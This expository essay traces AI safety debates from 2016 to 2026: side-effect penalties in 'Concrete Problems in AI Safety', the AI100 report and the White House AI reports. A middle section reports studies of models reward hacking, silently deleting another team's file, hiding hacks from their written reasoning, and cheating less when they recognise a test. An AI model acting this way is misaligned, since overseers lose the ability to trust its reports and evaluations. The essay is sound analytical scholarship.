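| What the robot does with the box | No penalty | Penalty, nobody else in the room | Penalty, colleague takes the book | Penalty, robot blocks the colleague |
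|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves it by the direct route | 7 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| Moves it round the vase | 5 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | −4 | −2 |

Blocking the colleague loses the robot 2 points but prevents a loss of 4, so it raises the score by 2 whatever the robot does with the box. Once the colleague appears, the robot can score at most −1, which it does by sparing the vase and keeping the colleague away from the shelf.

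Changing the size of the penalty does not help. It must exceed 2 points per object to protect the vase, because the detour takes two extra seconds. But with any penalty above 2 points, the robot also scores higher by blocking the colleague, and above 5 points it scores higher by leaving the box where it is.

Amodei and colleagues call this kind of penalty "very naive" and predict the same failure. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The colleague would have taken the book anyway, so the robot is not penalized for the gap on the shelf, and blocking the colleague now counts as a change. With the same numbers, taking the detour scores 1 if the robot lets the colleague pass and −5 if it blocks them.

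The better version has its own problems. Standing still can cause harm, since a robot that suddenly stops work while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The designer also has to decide what counts as a change. A spinning fan could count as constant or as always changing, depending on how the program represents it.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on a date or require a clever robot. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a similar experiment that anyone could have run in 2016, in which a simple program moves a block past many vases, with a new layout each time so that it can't memorise the course. Yet a robot that obstructs a person to protect its score is a small version of what Bostrom feared from a superintelligent machine. Here a clumsy safety measure causes the behaviour, and a far more capable machine with the same penalty would have more ways to stop people from changing things.

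### Between machine learning and superintelligence

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses office robots as examples because public discussion of accidents had concentrated on "extreme scenarios", such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues explained that they thought people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and that using them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They cited critics who had made the same complaint, including the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had reviewed Bostrom's book.

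This is advice about how to have a useful discussion. Amodei and colleagues gave no opinion on how likely the extreme scenarios were, so readers could follow the advice whether they thought superintelligence was imminent or impossible.

Later, in a survey of related efforts, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a "futurist community" that includes Bostrom's institute and MIRI. It credits MIRI with studying some of the same problems, "albeit at a more philosophical level", and notes that these groups had not focused much on modern machine learning. The paper distinguishes its approach by method, proposing experiments on existing kinds of system whose results should be useful against many risks, "both short- and long-term". This is one of the few places where it uses the terms of the 2015 list, and it applies both to its own research.

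The same survey also lists work on fairness, privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Amodei and colleagues considered this research urgent and promising, and said that many of the topics overlapped with accidents, but they gave fairness one line: "How can we make sure ML systems don't discriminate?" Their definition of an accident would cover much of this work. If a hiring program learns from unrepresentative records and rejects good candidates because they are women, the result is harmful, unintended and due to poor design. Leaving fairness to other researchers was a reasonable way to keep the paper short, but the definition didn't require it.

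"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still considered how risks would change over time. It drew on earlier informal writing about AI safety by two of its six co-authors, including Jacob Steinhardt's 2015 essay "Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems". Amodei and colleagues also expected accidents to matter more in future because of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy. A speech recogniser that only makes suggestions can do limited harm, whereas a machine that controls an industrial process may do damage before anyone can correct it. They conceded that reward hacking might not occur in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or that developers could fix it without much harm. They were forecasting gradual change, with no point at which a near-term problem becomes a long-term one.

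In their conclusion, Amodei and colleagues called small accidents "a very concrete threat" and also a danger to public trust. They considered the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge" but thought it prudent to prepare for it. They did not specify how large these accidents might be, so their conclusion, like the 2015 open letter, suited readers worried about faulty equipment as well as those worried about extinction.

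The vagueness of "accident" helped the paper reach readers concerned with either short-term or long-term risks, but it hides a gap in the argument, because work on small accidents will not necessarily prevent large ones. The paper's trip wire, for example, might catch a weak system and miss a strong one.

### One list for two purposes

In 2016 the White House asked the public for comments on AI, and both kinds of reader replied. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces extracts from the replies.

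X, the research laboratory formerly called Google X, endorsed all five topics as "the right technical challenges for innovators to keep in mind". It was interested in "better and safer real-world products".

Bostrom, replying for the Future of Humanity Institute, recommended four "shovel ready" research topics as especially promising for "addressing long term concerns". Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, have the same names as problems in the paper, and he cited Christiano's work on the first. The paper also briefly mentions the other two, interruptibility and learning what users value, which resemble corrigibility and value alignment in the 2015 list.

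So a company laboratory and the best-known writer on superintelligence asked for some of the same research, for different reasons. Neither was independent of the paper, since Google employees had helped write it and its acknowledgements include Dewey and others from the circle around Bostrom's institute. The replies show that the problems could serve both purposes, but they don't show how many companies, or how many people worried about superintelligence, agreed.

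Google's own reply praised "Concrete Problems" for its approach to safety and applauded researchers who were looking at "short-term questions of bias and discrimination". The paper had not called fairness a short-term question. It had avoided time labels and left the subject of fairness to others.

### What does the word "accident" leave out?

The most direct criticism of the classification came from two researchers at the AI Now Institute in New York. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with things that had gone wrong in practice. (Their short workshop paper appeared online in 2024 but cites nothing later than 2020.)

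Car crashes served as the example for safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber already had the technical means to notice inattentive drivers, but managers rarely reviewed how drivers behaved. Federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

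In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed into a truck near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The system failed to tell the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden the car at any time, but investigators found that he relied on it too much and did not understand its limits, so being able to override it was of little use.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight with a cancer-treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept the system from learning from patients' records, so it learned from medical guidelines and journals. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and the hospital closed the project before any doctor trusted the system enough to use it on a patient. Watson was also slow to respond to new evidence. In 2018 regulators approved a cancer drug after results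 from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private records. The company stood to gain from the contest, while its customers bore the risk. Raji and Dobbe argue that the idea of a side effect assumes a well-meaning designer, although the people who control a system sometimes knowingly put their own interests first. They also point to harms that occur before a system makes any decision, such as collecting millions of faces without permission, paying people badly to label disturbing images, and using large amounts of energy.

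They conclude that safety research should study real failures, pay attention to how engineers actually build and maintain systems, and give affected people a say in what counts as safe.

Some of the cases fit the 2016 categories only loosely. The Uber crash happened while the company was collecting data, but failing to recognise a pedestrian in an unexpected place looks more like distributional shift than reckless exploration. The Netflix case was not an accident in the 2016 sense, and Amodei and colleagues had explicitly left privacy to others. A few chosen examples can't show how often each kind of failure happens.

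The two crashes are a harder objection to answer. They were clearly accidents, but better software was only part of what might have prevented them. Amodei and colleagues ask where the designer went wrong, and that question doesn't obviously cover a manager who has a monitoring system and doesn't look at it.

Amodei and colleagues do not appear to have replied in print, though *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites the two papers side by side. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contains part of an answer. It warns that good methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought by designers, and it says the real aim is to avoid harming other people's interests. It offers no advice on what to do when a company's interests conflict with those of other people. Dobbe continued the criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

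### Reward hacking ten years later

In 2016 the real examples of reward hacking were mostly curiosities. Game-playing programs exploited glitches to win. A circuit designed automatically to keep time instead became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues predicted that the problem would become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex.

By 2026 testers were measuring reward hacking in leading commercial models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, records how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one test, a model that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team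 was still using, and did not report it. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking, but it also closely resembles the broken vase, an example of a negative side effect in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

Some evidence supports the prediction that reinforcement learning would make matters worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI testing, cites a comparison of two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The original exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases, and a version with extra reinforcement learning did so in 13.9 per cent. The comparison covers only one family of models on one test, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining rates from different tests.

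The most worrying measurement is how much of the cheating people can see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, that also put pressure on this reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but solutions that looked like hacks became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

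If the rise in suspicious solutions is a fair measure of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run without the pressure on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate. The training had in effect rewarded the model for not mentioning its hacks, much as rewarding a robot for seeing no mess teaches it to shut its eyes.

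Trip wires have also had problems. A forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a deliberate loophole. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in 7 per cent when the instructions included a line saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work on a single task. But if other models also behave better when they recognise a test, low rates of cheating in tests may be a poor guide to how they behave in actual use.

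## Why did the AI100 study stop at 2030?

The first AI100 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out on 1 September 2016. It describes how AI might change a typical North American city over fifteen years, whereas "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives no dates.

A standing committee of seven, chaired by Barbara Grosz of Harvard and including Eric Horvitz, decided what the AI100 report should cover, and a panel of 17 under Peter Stone of the University of Texas wrote it. The panel included AI researchers from universities and companies, along with scholars of law, politics, policy and economics who knew about AI. Oren Etzioni, one of the researchers irritated by the public alarm about AI, was a member, but none of the three people who wrote the 2015 research priorities were.

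### A city and a deadline

When Stanford launched AI100 in December 2014, the committee expected to spend several years choosing a subject and recruiting a panel. Grosz and Stone write that within a few months AI was entering daily life, and attracting public attention, too quickly for that. The committee settled the panel's instructions in the summer of 2015, and the panel began work that autumn. Its members held brainstorming sessions online, drafted sections of the report in a single day at a conference in February 2016, and agreed on the main messages at another conference in July. (Grosz and Stone place the July meeting in 2017, but it must have been in 2016, since the report appeared that September.)

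The committee had also considered surveying AI's subfields or studying a single technology or industry. It chose a city because many kinds of AI would be part of the same people's lives there, and a North American city because the panel did not have time to properly cover the variety of cities elsewhere.

The focus on city life also kept military uses out of the report. The 2030 horizon had little to do with that omission, since people were already campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2015. Grosz and Stone expected later panels to cover military uses. The blog post *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030* (2016), which has almost the same title as the report, pointed out that manufacturing, agriculture, retail and finance were missing too.

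The panel chose eight areas of city life. In each, it looked back fifteen years and then forward fifteen.

| Area | What the panel expected by 2030 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Self-driving cars are common, and people own fewer cars and live further from work | Safe, reliable hardware |
| Home and service robots | Robots deliver packages, clean offices and guard buildings, each with a narrow job | Safe, reliable hardware |
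| Healthcare | AI helps doctors with decisions and monitors patients | Working smoothly with human experts |
| Education | Software gives pupils individual tuition alongside human teachers | Working smoothly with human experts |
| Low-resource communities | Agencies predict which children are at risk of lead poisoning and distribute food better | Public trust |
| Public safety and security | Police and other agencies rely heavily on cameras, drones and crime prediction | Public trust |
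| Employment | AI takes over tasks more often than whole jobs, though taxi and truck drivers may lose theirs | Fear that machines will push people aside |
| Entertainment | Entertainment becomes more interactive and personal | Less contact between people |

The panel was much more confident about self-driving cars than about household robots. It repeated a forecast that people would widely adopt self-driving cars by 2020. It noted that companies had sold robot vacuum cleaners since 2001 but had found few other uses for robots in the home. Reliable machinery was expensive, and stairs made it hard for robots to move around a house.

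Forecasts like these are easy to check because they have a fixed date, and the one about 2020 turned out to be wrong. The committee had hoped that later readers would learn from the report's failures as well as its successes. The 2015 priorities list has no dates, so readers can't check it in the same way.

### What did "no cause for concern" cover?

The report's best-known finding is that there was "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel explained that nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", or was likely to in the near future.

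Read strictly, this covers a short period and one kind of danger. It leaves open what might happen after 2030. It also leaves out accidents as "Concrete Problems" defines them, because a robot can break a vase without having long-term goals. The panel discussed more ordinary failures elsewhere, including car crashes and biased decisions, and accepted that people could use AI to do harm.

Other passages go well beyond 2030. The panel's overview said that the superhuman robots in films were not "on the horizon or probably even possible". That claim has no end date, and the panel offered no argument for it. Max Tegmark objected in MIT Technology Review's *AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe* (2016) that the claim was controversial and that some AI researchers considered it too pessimistic about the technology.

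Stuart Russell told MIT Technology Review that he agreed there was no imminent threat. But he thought the panel, by dismissing people with long-term concerns, had implied "that there is no long-term risk", and he rejected that conclusion. The panel never explicitly wrote that, but Russell's reading is fair, since someone told that superhuman machines are probably impossible is unlikely to worry about them. Etzioni was blunter than the report he had helped write, telling the magazine that "the fearmongering is not based on any data".

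The panel also expected AI to advance gradually, which would give people time to adapt. It allowed that a small improvement might occasionally lead to a "game-changing" application, but it did not address Bostrom's argument that the last steps to superintelligence could be sudden. Its own history of self-driving cars is a reason for caution about expecting gradual progress. In 2004 every team failed to complete a desert course, but by 2015 companies were putting such cars on city streets. Few people had predicted this fifteen years earlier, in 2000.

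The panel did look further ahead on economics. It wrote that in the longer term AI might create wealth in a radically different way, that everyone should be entitled to a share, and that it was "not too soon for social debate" about how to divide the gains. Russell and colleagues had made much the same case for starting early on how to control very capable machines. The panel did not discuss an early start on control, presumably because it thought great wealth was likely and loss of control was not. If so, its judgement of what was plausible shaped the report at least as much as the 2030 cutoff did.

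### Why the panel left general AI out

Grosz and Stone write that the study concentrated on specialised AI because it was already part of daily life, whereas general AI was much further off and newspapers mentioned it often enough. They wanted to replace ideas from science fiction with an accurate picture of the technology.

They add that the panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. They cite the philosopher James Moor, who observed that people in ethical arguments usually agree about values and disagree about facts. On this view, specialists can help most by getting the facts right.

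Leaving out the views at both ends works well for questions on which specialists agree, such as what a robot vacuum cleaner can do. It works less well for long-term risk, because the specialists were divided. Russell, for example, knew as much about AI as anyone on the panel. The omission gave the report a sober tone, but readers could not see what the arguments were or why the panel had rejected them.

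The committee was also free to leave topics out because later panels could return to them. Grosz and Stone expected those panels to take up military uses and to cover more of the world, but they did not say the same about general AI.

A subject can be safely postponed only if people will still have enough time to prepare for it. Suppose a new panel started work every five years from 2015 and each looked fifteen years ahead, although later panels were free to choose a different horizon. The 2025 panel would look only as far as 2040, so the 2030 panel would be the first to consider a danger due in 2041. If that panel forecast the danger correctly, people would have eleven years to prepare, which would be plenty for rewriting traffic laws but might not be enough for solving Bostrom's control problem.

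### Reporters, officials and critics

The report reached a large audience. Grosz and Stone list coverage in the New York Times and on the BBC, NPR and Canadian radio. GeekWire, a technology news site, told readers to put away their nightmares of a robot uprising, "at least for the next 15 years". Digital Trends gave a vaguer time limit in its headline, *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us*. Both outlets kept some idea of the report's horizon, but they introduced a report about buses, hospitals and schools by talking about killer robots.

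Officials were interested too. When the Prime Minister of Finland announced a national AI strategy in February 2017, he invited Stone to speak. Grosz and Stone also mention requests for translations and workshops, and credit the study with some influence on the White House's work on AI. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) "builds on and extends" the study. Most of this evidence comes from Grosz and Stone, who led the project, and it shows more clearly that officials wanted advice than what they did with it.

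Among other things, the panel recommended more AI expertise at every level of government, more money for research on AI's social effects, and the removal of legal obstacles to examining companies' systems. American computer crime and copyright law left it unclear whether academics and journalists could take a commercial system apart to check it for bias or security flaws. These measures would be useful whether or not AI became more general.

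The panel's advice on regulation depended more on AI remaining specialised. The panel agreed that regulating "AI" in general would be misguided, because the term has no clear definition and the risks differ so much between fields such as medicine and transport. Each industry would need its own rules. The panel preferred broad goals combined with transparency and real enforcement, drawing on research into privacy law by Kenneth Bamberger and standing committee member Deirdre Mulligan. Companies in Spain and France, which had detailed rules, tended to concentrate on avoiding fines. In the United States and Germany, where the goals were vaguer but the transparency requirements were tough, companies took more responsibility for privacy.

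The panel noticed a difficulty with writing separate rules for each industry. Programmers build modern software from components that are used in many products. It would be impractical to hold every component to the standards for medical devices, but unwise to allow unregulated components in those devices. A general-purpose AI model is an extreme example, since the same model can give medical advice and steer a robot.

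HuffPost's *Being Human in the Age of Intelligent Machines* praised the AI100 report as a guide to the technology but complained that the standing committee included no social scientist, despite the report's constant references to "society". It interpreted the report's main message as "don't be afraid!" and criticized the panel for ignoring how thinking machines might affect people's idea of being human.

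The complaint about social science is a little harsh, given Mulligan's research and the economist and political scientist on the panel. HuffPost also asked whether workers who lose their jobs to machines should share in the profits, although the panel had raised that subject itself. But Grosz and Stone concede that the rushed schedule had left the panel less varied in discipline and geography than it should have been, and they write that the committee had since added members from the social sciences and humanities.

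### The later AI100 texts

The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues, 2021), came from another panel of 17. Only one member, the MIT roboticist Julie Shah, had also served on the first panel. According to Brown University (2021), the second panel included experts in psychology, public policy and sociology, which partly answers the critics.

The new panel was a good deal more worried than the one five years earlier, but mainly about harm that was already happening, so the emphasis was still on the near term. Brown University reports that AI's success had brought "a renewed urgency" to problems such as discrimination by algorithms and deliberate deception. According to GeekWire, the panel thought the field had reached a turning point and had to pay attention to how people were abusing AI in everyday life.

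The larger change came in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), a short article by four of AI100's leaders, including Horvitz and Stone. They regretted a "growing divide" between people who focus on short-term effects and those who focus on long-term effects, and called both critically important. The last of their ten recommendations is to study possible catastrophes, including "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". Horvitz had put loss of control on AI100's list of topics ten years earlier, but the first panel did not include it among its eight areas.

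The article differs sharply from the 2016 report on two other points. Horvitz and colleagues wanted researchers to give priority to the causes of "sudden advances" in what AI can do, although the first panel had expected no sudden jumps. They also called for laws to stop companies deploying powerful systems that do not meet standards of due diligence, whereas the first panel had opposed regulating AI in general. The four writers also recommended research on how AI might slowly change people's sense of identity, which was close to what HuffPost had found missing.

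The article is only a few pages long. Leaders of the project wrote it without a study panel, and they admit that its recommendations are "high-level and broad". Still, Stone had chaired the 2016 panel and Horvitz had helped to set its instructions, so new people with different views can't explain the change.

### Can the same AI drive a car and do the laundry?

The 2016 panel wrote that each use of AI needs "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". Two years later, Grosz and Stone called general-purpose AI science fiction, by which they meant something that "can be incorporated into any device to make it more intelligent". This is a lower standard than general AI in the usual sense, because a device can become more intelligent without matching a person at every mental task.

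*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, comes close to testing the claim directly. The company had general language models control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

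The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It never failed at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part from a conveyor belt onto a cart. The models did badly at household chores. Together they got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Folding the clothes, Grosz and Stone's example, would presumably be even harder.

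The results on real robots are similar. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two general language models above every system designed specifically to control robots. But in one set of tests with physical robots, the best language model finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Playground, which evaluates robot-control systems for their developers, calculates that this success rate would reach nine in ten within a year at the pace of the previous few months, but about one in four at the pace of the previous two years.

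General models still depend partly on specialised work. Playground suspects that developers trained the newest ones specifically for robots, because they do better than their programming skills would predict. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, and do better when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained. Other household robots learn one task at a time. An engineer interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and developers then train a model on the recordings.

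By Grosz and Stone's own definition, then, general-purpose AI was no longer science fiction ten years after the first AI100 report. Playing the piano and fitting machine parts may well need different programs, as they argued, but a language model can now write those programs itself after a little practice. Their warning to the public not to assume that a machine with one skill has others that seem related has held up better, since the model that made no mistakes on the abacus could not load a washing machine.

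## How did the 2016 White House reports turn the division into policy?

Six weeks after the AI100 report, the White House published its own report on where AI was heading. Many of the report's readers ran federal agencies, which write rules and fund research, so the White House had to say how much fears about far-future AI should influence current policy. It concluded that they should have almost no influence.

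### From a blog post to three reports

On 3 May 2016 the White House announced public workshops on AI and a new subcommittee to coordinate the government's work on AI. Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer of the United States, co-chaired the subcommittee. It was part of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government. Twenty departments and agencies joined the subcommittee, including the Pentagon, NASA and the Social Security Administration.

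The White House held five workshops with universities and other partners between 24 May and 7 July, and more than 2,000 people attended. Only the one in Pittsburgh was mainly about safety and control. The AI Now symposium in New York covered the economy and society, and the other three covered law, AI for social good and emerging technology.

Oren Etzioni, a member of the AI100 panel, opened the first workshop, in Seattle. Conn (2016) reports in *The White House Considers the Future of AI* that he argued people would have ample time to deal with general AI later and should work on jobs and privacy now. When an audience member questioned him, he added that software would behave in more unexpected ways as it became more complex.

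Conn, writing for the Future of Life Institute, thought much of this near-term work would also help later. Kay Firth-Butterfield, an ethics adviser at the AI company Lucid, gave her the example of transparency. Citizens already need to know how a program reached a decision about them, and a way to find out would also make later, more general systems easier to understand. Another speaker had designed traffic lights that anticipate traffic, but an early version didn't account for pedestrians. Conn thought a similar oversight could do far more damage in a more powerful system.

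In June officials also invited written comments and received 161. Besides the replies from Google, X and Bostrom, MIRI reproduces several that disagree sharply about general AI. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines can become sentient. Nate Soares, replying for MIRI, wrote that researchers instead worried about machines that pursue their programmed goals "all too well". The Niskanen Center, a think tank, asked officials not to use alarming language about a risk nobody could quantify. Industry was divided, and Boeing's Manuel Beltran wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

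The main result was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), whose cover letter is dated 12 October. The council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) came out alongside it and dealt with research funding. The plan received less press, according to the Computing Research Association (2016). A third report, on jobs, followed in December.

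### The same policies either way

*Preparing for the Future* describes the intelligence explosion and a "dystopian vision" in which people lose control of their destiny or die out, but concludes that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". It says the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears are justified. It recommends tackling the security, privacy and safety risks that already exist and paying for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

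A government normally has to estimate how likely a danger is before it decides what to do about it. If the same policies are best whether or not superintelligence is a real danger, the government doesn't need that estimate, and people who disagree about superintelligence can support the same programme.

The public comments gave this idea some support. Soares, of MIRI, took the danger seriously but recommended against broad regulation and asked for technical research. AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, yet it called research on safer AI urgent. It was also more open than MIRI to restricting AI in one respect, suggesting that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings so that people could supervise them.

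However, the council's list of policies already contains some research on long-term risks. Part of that research would be wasted if the fears were baseless, so including it requires some judgment about how likely they are to be right. The research was in effect the modest insurance that Russell and colleagues had recommended in 2015, though the council did not present it that way.

The speed of AI development is a larger difficulty. The council wanted the government to spend more on AI research than the roughly $1.1 billion it spent on unclassified work in 2015. Jason Furman, the President's chief economist, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. But if Bostrom was right that making a superintelligent machine safe would take longer than building one, faster progress could be harmful.

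Suppose that extra spending on AI brings economic benefits worth *B*. Suppose also that the fears are justified with probability *p*, and that in that case faster progress adds expected harm of *D*, because researchers have less time to prepare. The spending is then worthwhile only if

*B* > *p* × *D*.

With made-up values of $10 billion for *B* and $1 trillion for *D*, the spending is worthwhile only if *p* is below 1 per cent, so the best policy does depend on the probability.

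Officials could have replied that public money would hardly change the pace because private companies would do most of the work anyway, as the council expected, but this would also mean that the extra money brought smaller economic benefits. The disagreement later became public when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, advised officials in its *Recommendations to OSTP on the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* to "adopt caution" about long-term research that could produce general-purpose AI.

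The case for leaving current policy alone also depends on the assumptions that general AI is at least decades away, that people will see it coming, and that work on present risks is good preparation for it.

### "At least decades"

According to *Preparing for the Future*, private-sector experts thought nobody would achieve general AI "for at least decades", and the council agreed. Its cover letter calls it "very unlikely" that machines will match people's general intelligence within 20 years.

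Later in the report, the council cites a survey of AI researchers in which half of the respondents thought general AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. This is hard to reconcile with the cover letter. Someone who thought general AI 50 per cent likely by 2040, but less than 10 per cent likely by 2036, would have to see a more than 40 per cent chance of it arriving in the roughly four years between. Few people could have had a reason for such a precise belief, so many of the respondents presumably did not think general AI very unlikely by 2036.

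The council reasonably called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain", but its own footnote puts the range of expert opinion at "2030 to centuries from now", and 2030 was only 14 years away. The two October reports also differ on how much experts agreed. The Strategic Plan says that most AI researchers believed general AI was decades away, but that there was "no general consensus".

The council had some reason to distrust predictions that general AI would arrive soon. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. A review of 95 predictions from 1950 to 2012 found that most forecasters expected general AI within 20 years, no matter when they made their predictions.

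Yet the council also cites a study in which forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, which is a reason to distrust late dates too. The council notes that recent progress had surprised experts. On a well-known image recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015. "Decades away" was a reasonable best guess in 2016, but the evidence in the report does not support treating it as a minimum.

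The administration treated uncertainty about jobs differently. White House officials announced the December report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), in a post saying that AI might have no large new effect on the economy or might cause a major shock. They could not make specific predictions, so they wanted policymakers to prepare for the whole range of outcomes. They expected faster productivity growth, more demand for technical skills, and losses that would fall unevenly across places and occupations. They thought drivers' and cashiers' jobs were likely to change or disappear.

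The December report called for "aggressive policy action" to help the workers who lost out. It recommended that the government invest in AI, train people for new jobs and support them as they changed jobs.

There are good reasons to treat jobs differently from superintelligence. Automation had a long history, and governments already knew how to retrain workers or pay unemployment benefits, while nobody had comparable experience with superintelligence. But uncertainty alone can't explain why the reports recommended aggressive action on jobs and very little on superintelligence.

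### Would people see it coming?

Barack Obama stated this assumption most clearly in a Wired interview that MIRI quotes. He had read about the debate or at least talked to people in it, including Elon Musk, and he answered questions about Bostrom's book. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He saw some sense in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing, as a precaution. If it took three or five decades, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

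The council had asked researchers what such benchmarks might be, and their answers fell into three groups:

- One system gradually copes with broader and less structured tasks. An example would be a robot that does the full range of routine housework as well as a person.
- A single method replaces several of the separate methods that AI researchers then used for different kinds of problem.
- Researchers solve a particular technical problem. Many mentioned transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned in one task to another. A program trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn much faster to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

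*Preparing for the Future* responds most directly to the possibility of general AI in three of its 23 recommendations. Under these recommendations, the subcommittee would keep a list of milestones and report on them to senior officials, the government would watch for them in other countries, and companies would tell the government if they expected to reach one soon.

In 2016 most basic research came from universities and from companies that published their results, but the council saw that the government would find progress harder to follow if competition made companies more secretive. The council had only asked companies to report their progress, so they could decline when the information mattered most.

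Milestones are also useful as warnings only if they appear early enough. Researchers told the council that major advances in computer science often take 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to mature products. The Strategic Plan gives the World Wide Web and deep learning as examples of ideas that needed more than 30 years. If methods for controlling general AI took 15 years to develop, work that began at the first clear milestone would finish in time only if that milestone appeared at least 15 years before general AI. The council did not estimate how long before general AI any of its milestones would appear.

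An intelligence explosion would leave even less time. The council thought it "far from certain" that one was likely or even possible, and suggested that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually even after it surpassed human intelligence.

The milestones have not arrived together, either. By 2026 a single language model could translate, write poetry and program a computer, which covers much of what researchers had meant by transfer learning and a unified method. But language models controlling robots still could not do the laundry. An official watching for transfer learning would have raised the alarm some time ago, while one watching for a housework robot would not have raised it yet.

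### Do small risks prepare people for large ones?

The remaining assumption is that governments can best prepare for "longer-term speculative risks" by dealing with present ones. The council supported this by putting fairness and safety in the same chapter and arguing that they are technically related, because in both cases engineers try to prevent unintended behaviour and collect evidence that they have succeeded.

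One of its examples, from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, shows the connection. Suppose a website uses machine learning to find accounts with false names. Invented names are often unusual, so the program learns to treat any first name that appears only once as suspicious. Members of a small ethnic group may have names that are common among themselves but rare on the website, so the program will flag more of them as fakes, even though the data represent the population correctly. Nobody intended this, so it is an accident as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the term.

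Engineers who learn to anticipate such mistakes may well get better at anticipating larger ones. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Pittsburgh workshop that the best available method was to write a long list of possible bad outcomes and test for each. But designers can only list the outcomes they think of. The council describes a photo-captioning program that did well in general tests and then gave some dark-skinned people a grossly racist label. Its developers had not thought to check specifically how it labelled faces.

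In that case people saw the mistake and could correct it. The assumption depends on whether they could do the same with a very capable system, and two of the comments that MIRI reproduces disagree on this. AAAI wrote that losing control of an AI system "is no different" from losing control of other autonomous systems. If so, the methods that make aircraft and power plants safe should also work for AI, and present work is good preparation.

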